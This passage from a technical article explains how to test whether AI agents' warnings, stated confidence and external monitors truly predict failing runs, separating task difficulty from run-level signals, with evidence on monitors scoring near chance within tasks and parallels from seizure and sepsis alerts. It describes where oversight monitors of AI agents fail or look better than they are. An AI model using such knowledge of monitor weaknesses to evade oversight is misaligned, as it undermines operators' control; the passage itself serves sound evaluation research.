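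Within-task AUROC = Σ (failed runs × successful runs × the task's AUROC) / Σ (failed runs × successful runs)

The easy tasks drop out because they have no failures. Some researchers give every task equal weight instead, which increases the influence of tasks with only one or two failures. The tester should choose the weighting before seeing any results.

The ordinary AUROC, which pairs runs from anywhere, is the pooled AUROC. Each of its pairs comes either from one task or from two, so it splits into two parts:

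Pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of failure-success pairs that come from the same task. The invented agent has 100 such pairs in each of 10 tasks, or 1,000 of 90,000 pairs in total, so w is 1.1%. The cross-task AUROC is 0.753, so the pooled AUROC is 0.011 × 0.5 + 0.989 × 0.753 = 0.75. If the within-task AUROC rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1 and nothing else changed, the pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.756.

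In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) derived the same formula for models that solve mathematics problems and pointed out that w is zero when a tester runs each task only once. In that case, even a high pooled AUROC includes no comparison between two attempts at the same task. This applies to Kaddour and colleagues' results, because the coding agents they tested had only one attempt at each task.

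### What an operator can do with each kind of information

An operator who knows that a task is hard can give it to a stronger model, allow more attempts or do it by hand before the run starts. After the run, the operator can check the results more carefully.

In the earlier cost example, with 1 unit per check and 5 per undetected failure, checking every run with a warning gave a total cost of 350 units. An operator who knew which ten tasks were hard could ignore the warnings and check all 200 runs of those tasks, which would catch every failure for 200 units. The warnings would add nothing to this knowledge, because a run of a hard task fails half the time with or without one. They would still help an operator who faces new tasks and has no other way to tell which are hard.

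An operator deciding whether to stop or restart a run needs information about that run, beyond the difficulty of the task. Suppose a warning appears halfway through a hard task, and finishing the run and starting again would each succeed half the time. Restarting would then use twice as much compute as finishing, for the same chance of success.

Restarting after a warning saves compute only if more than 75% of the runs with a warning would fail. This assumes that a full run takes one unit of compute and succeeds half the time, so each success takes two units on average. Finishing the current run takes another 0.5 units and succeeds with probability q, which saves 2q units on average. Restarting is therefore better only if 2q is less than 0.5, or q is less than 25%. If the warning still appeared in 60% of the failed runs on hard tasks, it would have to appear in fewer than 20% of the successful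 ones, instead of 60%. Its within-task AUROC would then be above 0.70.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured certainty from token probabilities in five models that answered mathematics and science questions. On average across the question sets, every measure they tried was better at identifying which questions a model would get right than which of its answers to a single question were right. They then used certainty early in an answer to decide how many answers to generate for that question, and certainty near the end to weight each answer's vote. Compared with always generating 256 answers and taking the majority, this method used 82.4% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. The reduction in tokens came from adjusting the number of answers to each question, while the benefit of weighting the votes varied by model.

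### Predicting failure without looking at the run

The most thorough test of this kind on agents is *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, in which EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues analyzed public collections of repeated runs. One collection, LiveClawBench, covers ten domains, and the others consist of software tasks.

| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Share of model-task pairs with mixed outcomes | w |
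|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | three Llama-3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 28% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 22% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 41% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 5,000 | 35% | not reported |

The researchers built a predictor that scores each run by how often the same model fails the same task, without looking at the run itself. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5, because all runs of a task get the same score. On the invented agent's runs, the same predictor would have a pooled AUROC of 0.944, far above the warning's 0.75.

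A predictor can score well from information about the task alone, even without a record of past failures. On LiveClawBench, the difficulty tier and topic that the benchmark's designers assigned to each task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826 before the agent had done anything. The text of a software issue and the name of its repository were less informative, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

The pattern also holds outside agent work. Bulut used only the results of other attempts at the same problem to score 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The pooled AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had just one other attempt.

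A tester who builds such a predictor should leave each run's own result out of its score for the pooled figure, but use the task's plain failure rate for the within-task figure. Bulut describes the error that results from using the leave-one-out score within a task. In one of the invented agent's hard tasks, a failed run has 9 failures among the other 19 attempts, while a successful run has 10. Every successful run therefore looks riskier than every failed one, and the within-task AUROC is 0.

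### Monitors that read the run

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues next trained predictors on the opening turns of each run, using features such as error messages, repetition and the length of the agent's messages. On the SWE-agent runs, the two kinds of AUROC were far apart:

| Turns read | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
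| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On SWE-rebench, the within-task figure stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth, although the pooled figure was about 0.66. Monitors designed by other researchers did no better. EarlyEval, a released monitor, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on these runs before the agent took its first step, when its scores could only have reflected the task. After one step, its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. The researchers also rebuilt the Automata system and reproduced its published pooled result on complete runs, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. Probes that read the model's activations averaged 0.51. Overall, the early monitors fell between 0.50 and 0.55.

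Failures were easier to predict later in a run and in weaker agents. Among the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that greater capability itself makes failures harder to predict. But a monitor that works on one model may well stop working on a more capable successor.

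The researchers found a separate flaw in how others test monitors. A checkpoint at "the first 25% of the run" depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. Automata had an AUROC of 0.63 at such a checkpoint and 0.57 when given a fixed number of turns covering about as much of the run.

Bulut tested whether a similar result for mathematics problems held within individual problems. A probe of a model's activations at the fourth token of its solution had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, each with 256 attempts, the same probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.496. When Bulut fitted a separate probe to each problem, early activations predicted the outcome on three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. Failures were rare on those three, and on two of the problems the failed solutions were four to six times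 shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. An average near 0.5 can therefore hide a few tasks on which failing runs are easy to recognize.

### Stopping runs on a fixed budget

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to measure how useful each kind of information is. At each turn, a policy chose a task and drew one of that task's recorded runs at random. The replay then subtracted the tokens that run had used from the budget and gave the policy the run's outcome. The score was the number of different tasks solved before the budget ran out.

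In the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs, with a budget of 2 million tokens, working through the 500 tasks in order solved 53. Starting with the tasks that another model had solved most often relative to the tokens they needed solved 167. A policy with access to Qwen's true success rates solved only 173. These policies used average token counts from the complete record, so an operator without that record would do somewhat worse.

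The researchers then let a monitor stop runs after five turns, on 250 tasks with the Laguna-XS.2 model. Adding the monitor to a policy that already favored easier tasks lowered the number solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. With the monitor alone, the model solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than with the policy that favored easier ones, and no more than when it worked through the tasks in order.

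Finally, they simulated monitors with a chosen within-task AUROC to see how good a monitor must be for early stopping to help. The threshold was about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. A monitor whose errors were concentrated on harder tasks needed 0.90 or more. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

These thresholds apply to an operator who wants to solve as many tasks as possible and has easier ones waiting. An operator who needs one particular task done, or whose agent could cause damage by continuing, would need a separate calculation.

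### Applying the test to self-reports

Almost all of these monitors read the agent's log or its activations without asking the agent how well it expects to do. But a tester can calculate the same figures from the agent's stated confidence or its warnings, because the calculations work for any score.

An AI system's stated confidence can be a decent predictor of which tasks it tends to complete. *GraphACM* (2026) ran each task ten times and labeled the task successful if at least half of the runs succeeded. Across three models and three sets of agent tasks, stated confidence predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.769. Because each task has only one label, this result doesn't measure how well stated confidence distinguishes failed runs from successful runs of the same task.

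The measure for individual runs predates the work on agents. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) took pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. That share rose steadily with the gap between the two confidence scores. A small difference in confidence between two runs of a task is therefore weaker evidence of which one failed than a large difference.

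### Training an agent on its own outcomes

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara tested whether training could teach an agent to recognize its own failing runs. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the household chores in ALFWorld. At every step, it chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Part of its reward was one minus the Brier score of that confidence, so it earned the most by stating its true chance of success. The agent attempted each chore six times per round of training. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different rewards, and a control that earned a reward only for stating its confidence in the right format.

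The table gives the AUROC of the confidence stated in the first three steps. The between-task figure uses each task's average in place of the individual readings, so only differences between tasks affect it.

| Comparison | Untrained agent | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

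The pooled figure rose in all four versions, but the within-task figure, which Hathidara had named in advance as the measure of success, did not clearly change. No version met the criterion. However, only 7 to 13 tasks had mixed outcomes both before and after training, so a modest gain or loss could easily have gone undetected.

Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from the agent learning the base rate. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

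How the agent was trained helps explain why it learned about tasks rather than individual attempts. When all six attempts at a chore failed, the agent had no successful attempt to compare them with, and the reward pushed its confidence down at every step, including the first. The trained agents could indeed rank tasks before they received any feedback from the game. Hathidara suggests that to learn to tell attempts apart, an agent needs training signals that contrast attempts at the same task.

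The untrained agent scored 0.606 within tasks, with an interval from 0.515 to 0.696, so its stated confidence probably contained a little information about the attempt. A larger, 14-billion-parameter version of the model scored 0.456. Over whole attempts, the small agent scored 0.651, but a formula that used only the step number scored 0.750, because failed attempts last longer. Hathidara therefore also compared confidence only between attempts at the same step of the same task, which gave 0.633.

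TextWorld, a second text game, may be an exception. Training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, and both intervals excluded zero. But the gain disappeared over the full attempt, and a comparison with the control did not establish that the confidence reward had caused the early gain.

### The delegation game

If a model's stated confidence mostly follows difficulty, then how the model judges difficulty matters. It might use some internal sign of whether it knows the answer, or features of the question that anyone could see. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) separated these two possibilities with a game that involves no confidence ratings.

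A model first sees how an imaginary teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible as a team. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already recorded each model's answers outside the game, so could check whether it delegated those questions.

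After accounting for surface features such as topic and question length, Ackerman found that the correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer never exceeded about 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Where token probabilities were available, the correlation between earlier uncertainty and delegation was higher, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. So some models probably use an internal signal, and newer models used it more than older ones.

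But surface features often predicted the decisions as well or better, and the models sometimes used them wrongly. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, not lower. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets.

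Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. Compared with the models' delegation decisions, these ratings mostly depended more on surface features and less on the models' earlier uncertainty. An operator who relies on stated confidence may therefore be using the weaker signal.

Even the internal signal in this game is about the question. Each model had one recorded answer per question, so perfect delegation would have shown that the model knew which questions were hard for it, but not whether it could tell which of twenty attempts at the same question would fail.

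### A chance test that holds the task fixed

A within-task AUROC of 0.55 may be luck. The tester can check this by shuffling the warnings:

1. Keep only the tasks with both failed and successful runs, and compute the within-task AUROC.
2. Within each task, shuffle the warnings among its runs. Each task keeps its number of warnings and its number of failures.
3. Recompute the within-task AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999.
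5. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. The p-value is (that count + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

For the invented agent, the shuffled results have a standard deviation of 0.036, so about 95% of them lie between 0.43 and 0.57. The real result of 0.5 is in the middle of that range, as expected if the warnings contained no information about the run.

Suppose the tester shuffles the warnings among all 1,000 runs and recomputes the pooled AUROC. On average, 15 of the 150 shuffled warnings are on failed runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4. In the real data, 60 are, so no shuffle comes close and the p-value is 0.0001. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the warnings are unrelated to failure. But any warning that appears more often on hard tasks is related to failure, so this result is no evidence that the agent can recognize a failing run.

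Shuffling warnings across tasks makes chance results look significant too often, even if the AUROC is then computed within each task. The shuffle spreads the warnings evenly, so they appear in about 15% of hard runs instead of 60%, and the AUROC's standard deviation shrinks from 0.036 to 0.025. *A Permutation Test on Complex Sample Data* (2017) found the same problem in survey data, where ignoring clusters produces misleadingly low p-values if members of a cluster tend to share a label.

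According to *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026), shuffling within each group is valid even for small samples if the group's observations are interchangeable. For an agent, every run of a task should therefore use the same model and prompts and start afresh. If the agent remembers its earlier attempts, or the developer updates the model halfway through, the runs are no longer interchangeable.

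*An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017) describes a version of the test that sums the absolute values of the groups' separate results. This version could detect a warning that ranks runs correctly in some tasks and backwards in others. An operator could not use that warning without knowing which tasks it ranks backwards, so the ordinary average is a better default.

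The tester should also check that the test can find a signal when there is one. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found that their activation probes scored 1.000 when given a feature that contained the outcome and close to 0.5 when given random noise. When they applied the shuffling test to the predictors that read an agent's visible behavior, the best early result had a p-value of 0.027, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests they had run.

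### How many repeated runs are enough

Tasks that always fail or always succeed contribute nothing to this test. If each run of a task fails with probability f, the chance that r runs include both outcomes is

1 − fʳ − (1 − f)ʳ

| Failure rate of the task | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

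Repeating tasks that the agent almost always solves therefore mostly wastes runs. Hathidara also tried the trained agent on shopping tasks, where it succeeded less than 2% of the time. Only two or three tasks had both successes and failures, too few to estimate a within-task AUROC.

For a graded score without ties, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues give the standard deviation of the shuffled results directly. With F failed and S successful runs in each task, it is

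√(Σ F × S × (F + S + 1) / 12) / Σ (F × S)

As a rule of thumb, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a within-task AUROC 2.8 standard deviations above 0.5. With the invented agent's 10 hard tasks, a tester could detect an AUROC of 0.60 but would usually miss one of 0.55. The tester would need about 40 such tasks, or 800 runs, to detect 0.55. In the activation study with Laguna-XS.2, 142 tasks with mixed outcomes were enough to rule out an AUROC of 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53.

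When repeated runs cost too much, the tester can measure how much the self-report improves a prediction based on task difficulty. Bulut did this with signals from the first 512 tokens of a solution. Difficulty level, topic, simple text features and the model's identity predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the early signals raised it to 0.85. The interval for the gain was −0.05 to +0.17, so the signals might have added nothing or a fair amount. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues got a clearer result from the larger LiveClawBench collection. The results of other runs of the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and a predictor that also used the entire current run reached 0.923.

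## Whether the warning comes before the failure

The hypothetical agent gives a warning in 60 of its 100 failed runs. So far, these 60 runs have counted equally, whether the warning came at the second step or the last. An operator trying to save a run also needs to know how much time is left between the warning and the failure.

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records into a new database, a task that takes 40 steps. At step 12, it writes a copying script that leaves out the phone numbers. At step 30, it deletes the old table, and after that nobody can recover the phone numbers. At step 40, it says it has finished, and an automatic check finds them missing.

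A warning predicts the failure if it comes before the first error, as when the agent writes at step 9 that it isn't sure which column holds the phone numbers. It detects the failure if it comes after the error but during the run. If the agent remarks at step 20 that the new table looks too narrow, the operator can still fix the script, but the same remark at step 35 comes too late. A warning after the run is an admission. OpenAI's confessions are all admissions, because the model writes them after its answer.

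### Measuring lead time

To tell these cases apart, the tester has to put a time on four events:

| Event | How to find its time | Step in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Record when the readout reaches the operator's screen | 9, 20 or 35 |
| First error | Have someone who can't see the warnings read the finished log | 12 |
| Last useful moment | Reload saved copies of the run, correct the error, and find the last step from which the run still succeeds | 29 |
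| Final outcome | Apply the failure criterion when the run ends | 40 |

The last useful moment is the hardest to find, because finding it requires a test environment that the tester can save and reload. Some failures have no first error, for example when an agent never makes a required check. The tester can then use the last step at which the agent could still have made the check.

Lead time runs from the warning to the failure, which for an operator means the moment after which nobody can prevent it:

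Lead time = step of the last useful moment − step of the warning

The run became impossible to save at step 29, so the warning at step 20 has a lead time of 9 steps and the one at step 35 has a lead time of −6. A tester who knew only that the run failed, and not when it became impossible to save, would have to measure to the end of the run at step 40. That gives lead times of 20 and 5 steps, so both warnings would look useful. The two measures agree only when the operator can still fix everything at the last step, as in most web research.

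Suppose that, of the agent's 60 warnings in failed runs, 10 come before the first error, 35 come after it but in time, and 15 come too late. The sensitivity is still 60%, but the agent warns in time in only 45% of failed runs and predicts the failure in only 10%. If the operator needs five steps to read the log and intervene, warnings with a lead time under five steps also come too late.

A median lead time can hide this because it covers only the failures that came with a warning and leaves out the 40 that did not. An agent that warned at the first step of every run would have the longest possible lead time. A more informative measure is the share of all failures that had at least a given number of steps' notice, reported with the false alarm rate.

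### Confidence at every step

The most direct evidence on timing comes from Li and colleagues' tests of web-research agents. They used five models with openly available weights and between 27 billion and a trillion parameters. The models answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times, for a total of about 26,000 runs. The agents could search the web and read pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls, and another model compared their answers with the known ones.

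At each step, the researchers recorded the agent's stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities. Across all runs of at least 11 steps, they calculated the AUROC at 11 evenly spaced points from start to finish, using what the agent had produced by each point. The averages given earlier, at most 0.60 halfway and 0.85 for stated confidence at the end, cover 15 combinations of model and question set. All the measures were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete, so most of the rise came in the last tenth.

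Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current confidence raised the AUROC at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers trained on all five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

An alarm at the halfway point would be of little use. If it went off whenever confidence was below 90, it would catch 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. With a threshold of 80, it would catch 62% of the failures, and 68% of the flagged runs would fail.

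The table gives the AUROC of each model's stated confidence. It also gives results for three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.

| Model | Tasks | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
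| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Research | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Research | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Command line | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Command line | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | Command line | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early results to changes of direction, like those in the headmaster case. They searched the agents' text for 24 patterns, such as announcements that the agent would try a different approach. When checked against 200 hand-labeled runs, nearly every change the search flagged was real, though it missed about a quarter of the changes. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 37% and 1.3.

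Before the last change of direction, the correlation between stated confidence and success was below 0.15. Five steps after the change, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions might cause both the changes and the poor early signal, so the researchers split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by difficulty. On the easiest questions, the AUROC rose from 0.57 just before the last change to 0.77 five steps after it. On the hardest, it rose from 0.49 to 0.74.

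This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because five steps after the last change, the agent is also five steps closer to the answer. Confidence might become more informative simply because the agent has gathered more evidence. One could separate these two explanations by comparing steps at the same distance from the end, some with a recent change of direction and some without.

The wording of the question may also have contributed to the weak early readings. In the main experiment, the agent estimated how likely its current step was to turn up relevant information, not how likely its final answer was to be correct. With one model, Li and colleagues tried two other prompts, which asked for the probability that the current path would lead to the correct answer. The early readings were still weak. But an agent that expects to drop its current path should give a low probability even if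 it expects to succeed in the end. None of the three prompts covered the agent's overall chance of success, whichever path it took.

The command-line results suggest that early confidence can be more informative when the agent's actions have lasting effects. A failed search changes nothing, whereas a bad command may alter files that later steps depend on. Changes of direction were also rarer in the command-line runs, at 2.1 per run. But these figures pool different tasks, so some of the early AUROC may reflect differences in task difficulty. They also fit poorly with the coding-agent results, where confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, although a separate copy of the model gave those estimates.

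### Restarting afterwards or intervening midway

If confidence becomes informative only at the end, the operator might do better to let the run finish and then decide whether to repeat it. Li and colleagues compared two published methods on two models and all three sets of research questions. In AUQ, the agent pauses whenever its stated confidence drops below 80, reflects, makes a new plan and continues. In BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes its run and, if its final confidence is below 90, starts again from scratch with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts.

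The researchers counted every step, including reflections and repeated attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models on all three sets, and accuracy kept rising as they allowed more attempts.

For research questions, this is good evidence for the second method as a whole. It is weaker evidence that waiting is better than acting early, because the methods also use different thresholds and give the agent different help. A restarted agent starts over with a hint, while an interrupted agent only pauses to think. A cleaner experiment would restart some runs at a fixed step and others after they finish, with the same hint. A third group, restarted at random, would show how much of the benefit comes from extra attempts alone.

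The advice also depends on failure doing little harm. A wrong answer to a research question wastes some computing time, and the agent can try again. In the database task, the agent has low confidence at step 40, ten steps after it deleted the phone numbers, and restarting won't bring them back.

### Progress in a live run

An operator watching a live run can't tell when the agent has reached the halfway point used in these results, because that point depends on the run's final length. The percentage checkpoints in other tests of monitors have the same limitation.

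This scaling can also make a signal look better than it is. If failed runs last longer, their halfway point comes at a later step, so a signal that only drifts with the step number will still differ between failures and successes. Stated confidence in research tasks had a poor AUROC even with this possible advantage, which strengthens the negative result. The same effect is a reason for caution about more encouraging results.

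Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, monitor GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp by reading its unfinished logs for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, the monitor had 0.81 and confidence had 0.93. But half of a long run contains more searches than half of a short one, so more of them can fail. Repeating the comparison at fixed step counts would show how much of the monitor's early advantage comes from this difference.

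A live system can use the number of steps taken, the time elapsed, or the share of the step limit used. At each checkpoint, the tester should compare only runs still going, because a run that ended at step 8 can't receive a warning at step 10. Results at step 40 therefore describe only runs that reached step 40.

Another option is to tie the reading to what the agent is doing. Mao (*Thesis Proposal*, 2026) plans to sort an agent's actions into types and look for patterns, such as a drop in confidence when the agent moves from looking things up to writing its answer. Software could detect that move during a run of any length. The proposal has no results yet from its planned tests on agents.

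### Alarms that are on for part of the time

Some agents work continuously, without separate runs. An agent that handles a company's email for months will fail now and then, but the time between failures isn't divided into successful runs that can be counted. *False alarm rate* therefore loses its ordinary meaning.

Researchers who try to forecast epileptic seizures from brain recordings have the same difficulty. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*, explain that the usual formula for false alarms needs the number of correct non-alarms, which has no clear definition in a continuous recording. Seizure researchers instead count false alarms per hour or measure the share of time the alarm is on.

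*The seizure prediction characteristic* (Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues, 2003) defines a correct alarm with two intervals. The first is the minimum notice that a patient or device needs to react. The second is the window after that in which the seizure should occur. For an agent, a tester might ask for three steps' notice and a ten-step window. A failure one step or 30 steps after the warning would then count as missed.

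A long window makes any alarm look good. Winterhalder and colleagues give the share of seizures that random alarms would catch:

Share caught by chance = 1 − e^(−alarms per hour × window in hours)

With one false alarm per hour and a 50-minute window, alarms that go off at random would catch 57% of seizures. Alarms that go off at regular intervals would catch 83%. According to *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, a long enough window with frequent enough seizures can push any method's sensitivity towards 100%.

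The same review describes a remedy by Snyder and colleagues, which is to compare the alarm with a random one that is on for the same share of the time. A random alarm that is on for a fraction t of the time catches about t of the failures, so the tester subtracts t from the real alarm's sensitivity. *Seizure forecasting* (Andrzejak, Zaveri and colleagues, 2023) describes a wristband study in which forecasts beat chance in 43% of 69 patients. Among those patients, the alarm caught 75.6% of seizures but was on for 43.7% of the time, so the gain over chance was about 32 percentage points.

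To find out whether a gain could be luck, the tester can use the binomial formula in *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction*. If there are N failures, the probability that a random alarm catches n or more of them is

p = Σ (from k = n to N) C(N, k) × tᵏ × (1 − t)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k failures out of N.

Suppose the email agent's alarms cover 20% of its steps and catch 9 of 20 independent failures. The sensitivity is 45%, which is 25 points above chance. Random alarms covering the same share of steps would catch 4 failures on average, and would catch 9 or more about 1% of the time. They would catch 7 or more about 9% of the time, so 7 catches would not be convincing.

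An alarm can look better than it is if the failures are not independent. When a mail server goes down, the agent may fail at several messages in a row, and one lucky alarm will catch them all. Suppose the 20 failures came in 8 bursts, and the 9 that the alarm caught came from three bursts of three failures each. The alarm then caught 3 of 8 bursts, and a random alarm would do at least that well about 20% of the time. Seizures cluster too, and *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* labels a seizure as a "lead seizure" only if at least four hours had passed since the one before. A tester can likewise count only the first failure in each burst, with the minimum gap between bursts fixed in advance.

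The formula is also unreliable if alarms and failures both become more common at the same times. If most failures happen late in a task, an alarm that stays on for the last fifth of the task will catch far more than a fifth of the failures. Andrzejak and colleagues (2009) point out that formulas of this kind test several assumptions at once, including that alarms occur at a constant rate. A low p-value may only mean that the alarm rate isn't constant.

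One recommended test of seizure forecasts is to generate artificial alarm sequences that share every feature of the real ones except a connection with the seizures, and check whether the real alarms predict the seizures better. A test can also change the seizure times instead of the alarms. *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device* generated 100 alternative sets of seizure times for each patient, keeping the number of seizures and the distribution of gaps between them.

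If an agent repeats the same task, the tester can swap whole alarm records between runs, keeping each alarm at its original step number. The alarms in the swapped records still cluster and still tend to come late in the run. If the real records catch more failures than nearly all of the swapped ones, the timing of the alarms contains information about the individual run.

The 2023 review notes that there is no single chance level and recommends testing against several. It also mentions a human parallel to self-reports. Several groups have found that patients predict their own seizures better than chance. But in a trial with implanted electrodes, patients' seizure diaries did not correlate significantly with their actual seizures. A tester who relied on the diaries to determine when seizures occurred could not have evaluated the forecasts.

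### Warnings that draw on late information

A warning can pass all of these tests and still give the operator no new information. Researchers call it leakage when a predictor gets credit for using information that already reveals the outcome or would not be available in time.

Run length is one source of leakage. Testers often give each run a single score, such as its highest risk reading, and longer runs have more chances to produce a high one. Suppose an agent's readings are pure noise and cross the threshold at 2% of steps. A 20-step run will contain a warning 33% of the time, and a 40-step run 55% of the time. If successful runs take 20 steps and failed ones take 40, this noise predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.61.

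Hospital data show a larger effect. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined Epic Systems' widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over 31,951 hospital stays. The software scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. When they used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay for patients without sepsis, the AUROC was 0.86. When they judged each hour's prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24.

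The first method ignores false alarms that a sepsis patient received before the eight-hour window. The short stays of the other patients, whose median was under five hours, also raise its score. Tuttle and colleagues consider neither method fully satisfactory, but the second is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts would experience. The AUROC fell further, to 0.53, when they simulated muting the alert for eight hours each time it went off, as many hospitals do. Early false alarms then silenced later, correct ones. An operator who snoozes an agent's warnings could miss correct ones in the same way.

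Error messages are another source of information, since the operator can count them without asking the agent. The tester should recompute the results using only warnings that came before the first error message, and compare the agent's full set of warnings with a rule that gives a warning at every error.

The hardest leakage to notice comes from the operator. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied the first version of Epic's alert in 77,582 hospital stays, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they had already ordered a relevant test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics. The researchers therefore scored the alert three times, with an earlier cutoff each time:

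| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians ordered a test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last cutoff, a patient with an alert was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient. The software's inputs included antibiotic orders, so its alerts partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

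Part of the alert's last drop in AUROC, from 0.62 to 0.47, occurs because less information is available early in a stay, not because of leakage. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and relied on data such as vital signs and patient history. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so the earlier timing may account for more than half of the alert's drop. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the same version of the alert had a median lead time of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments.

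The second version seems much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before clinicians acted | Median lead time to sepsis | Median lead time to clinicians' action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
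| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
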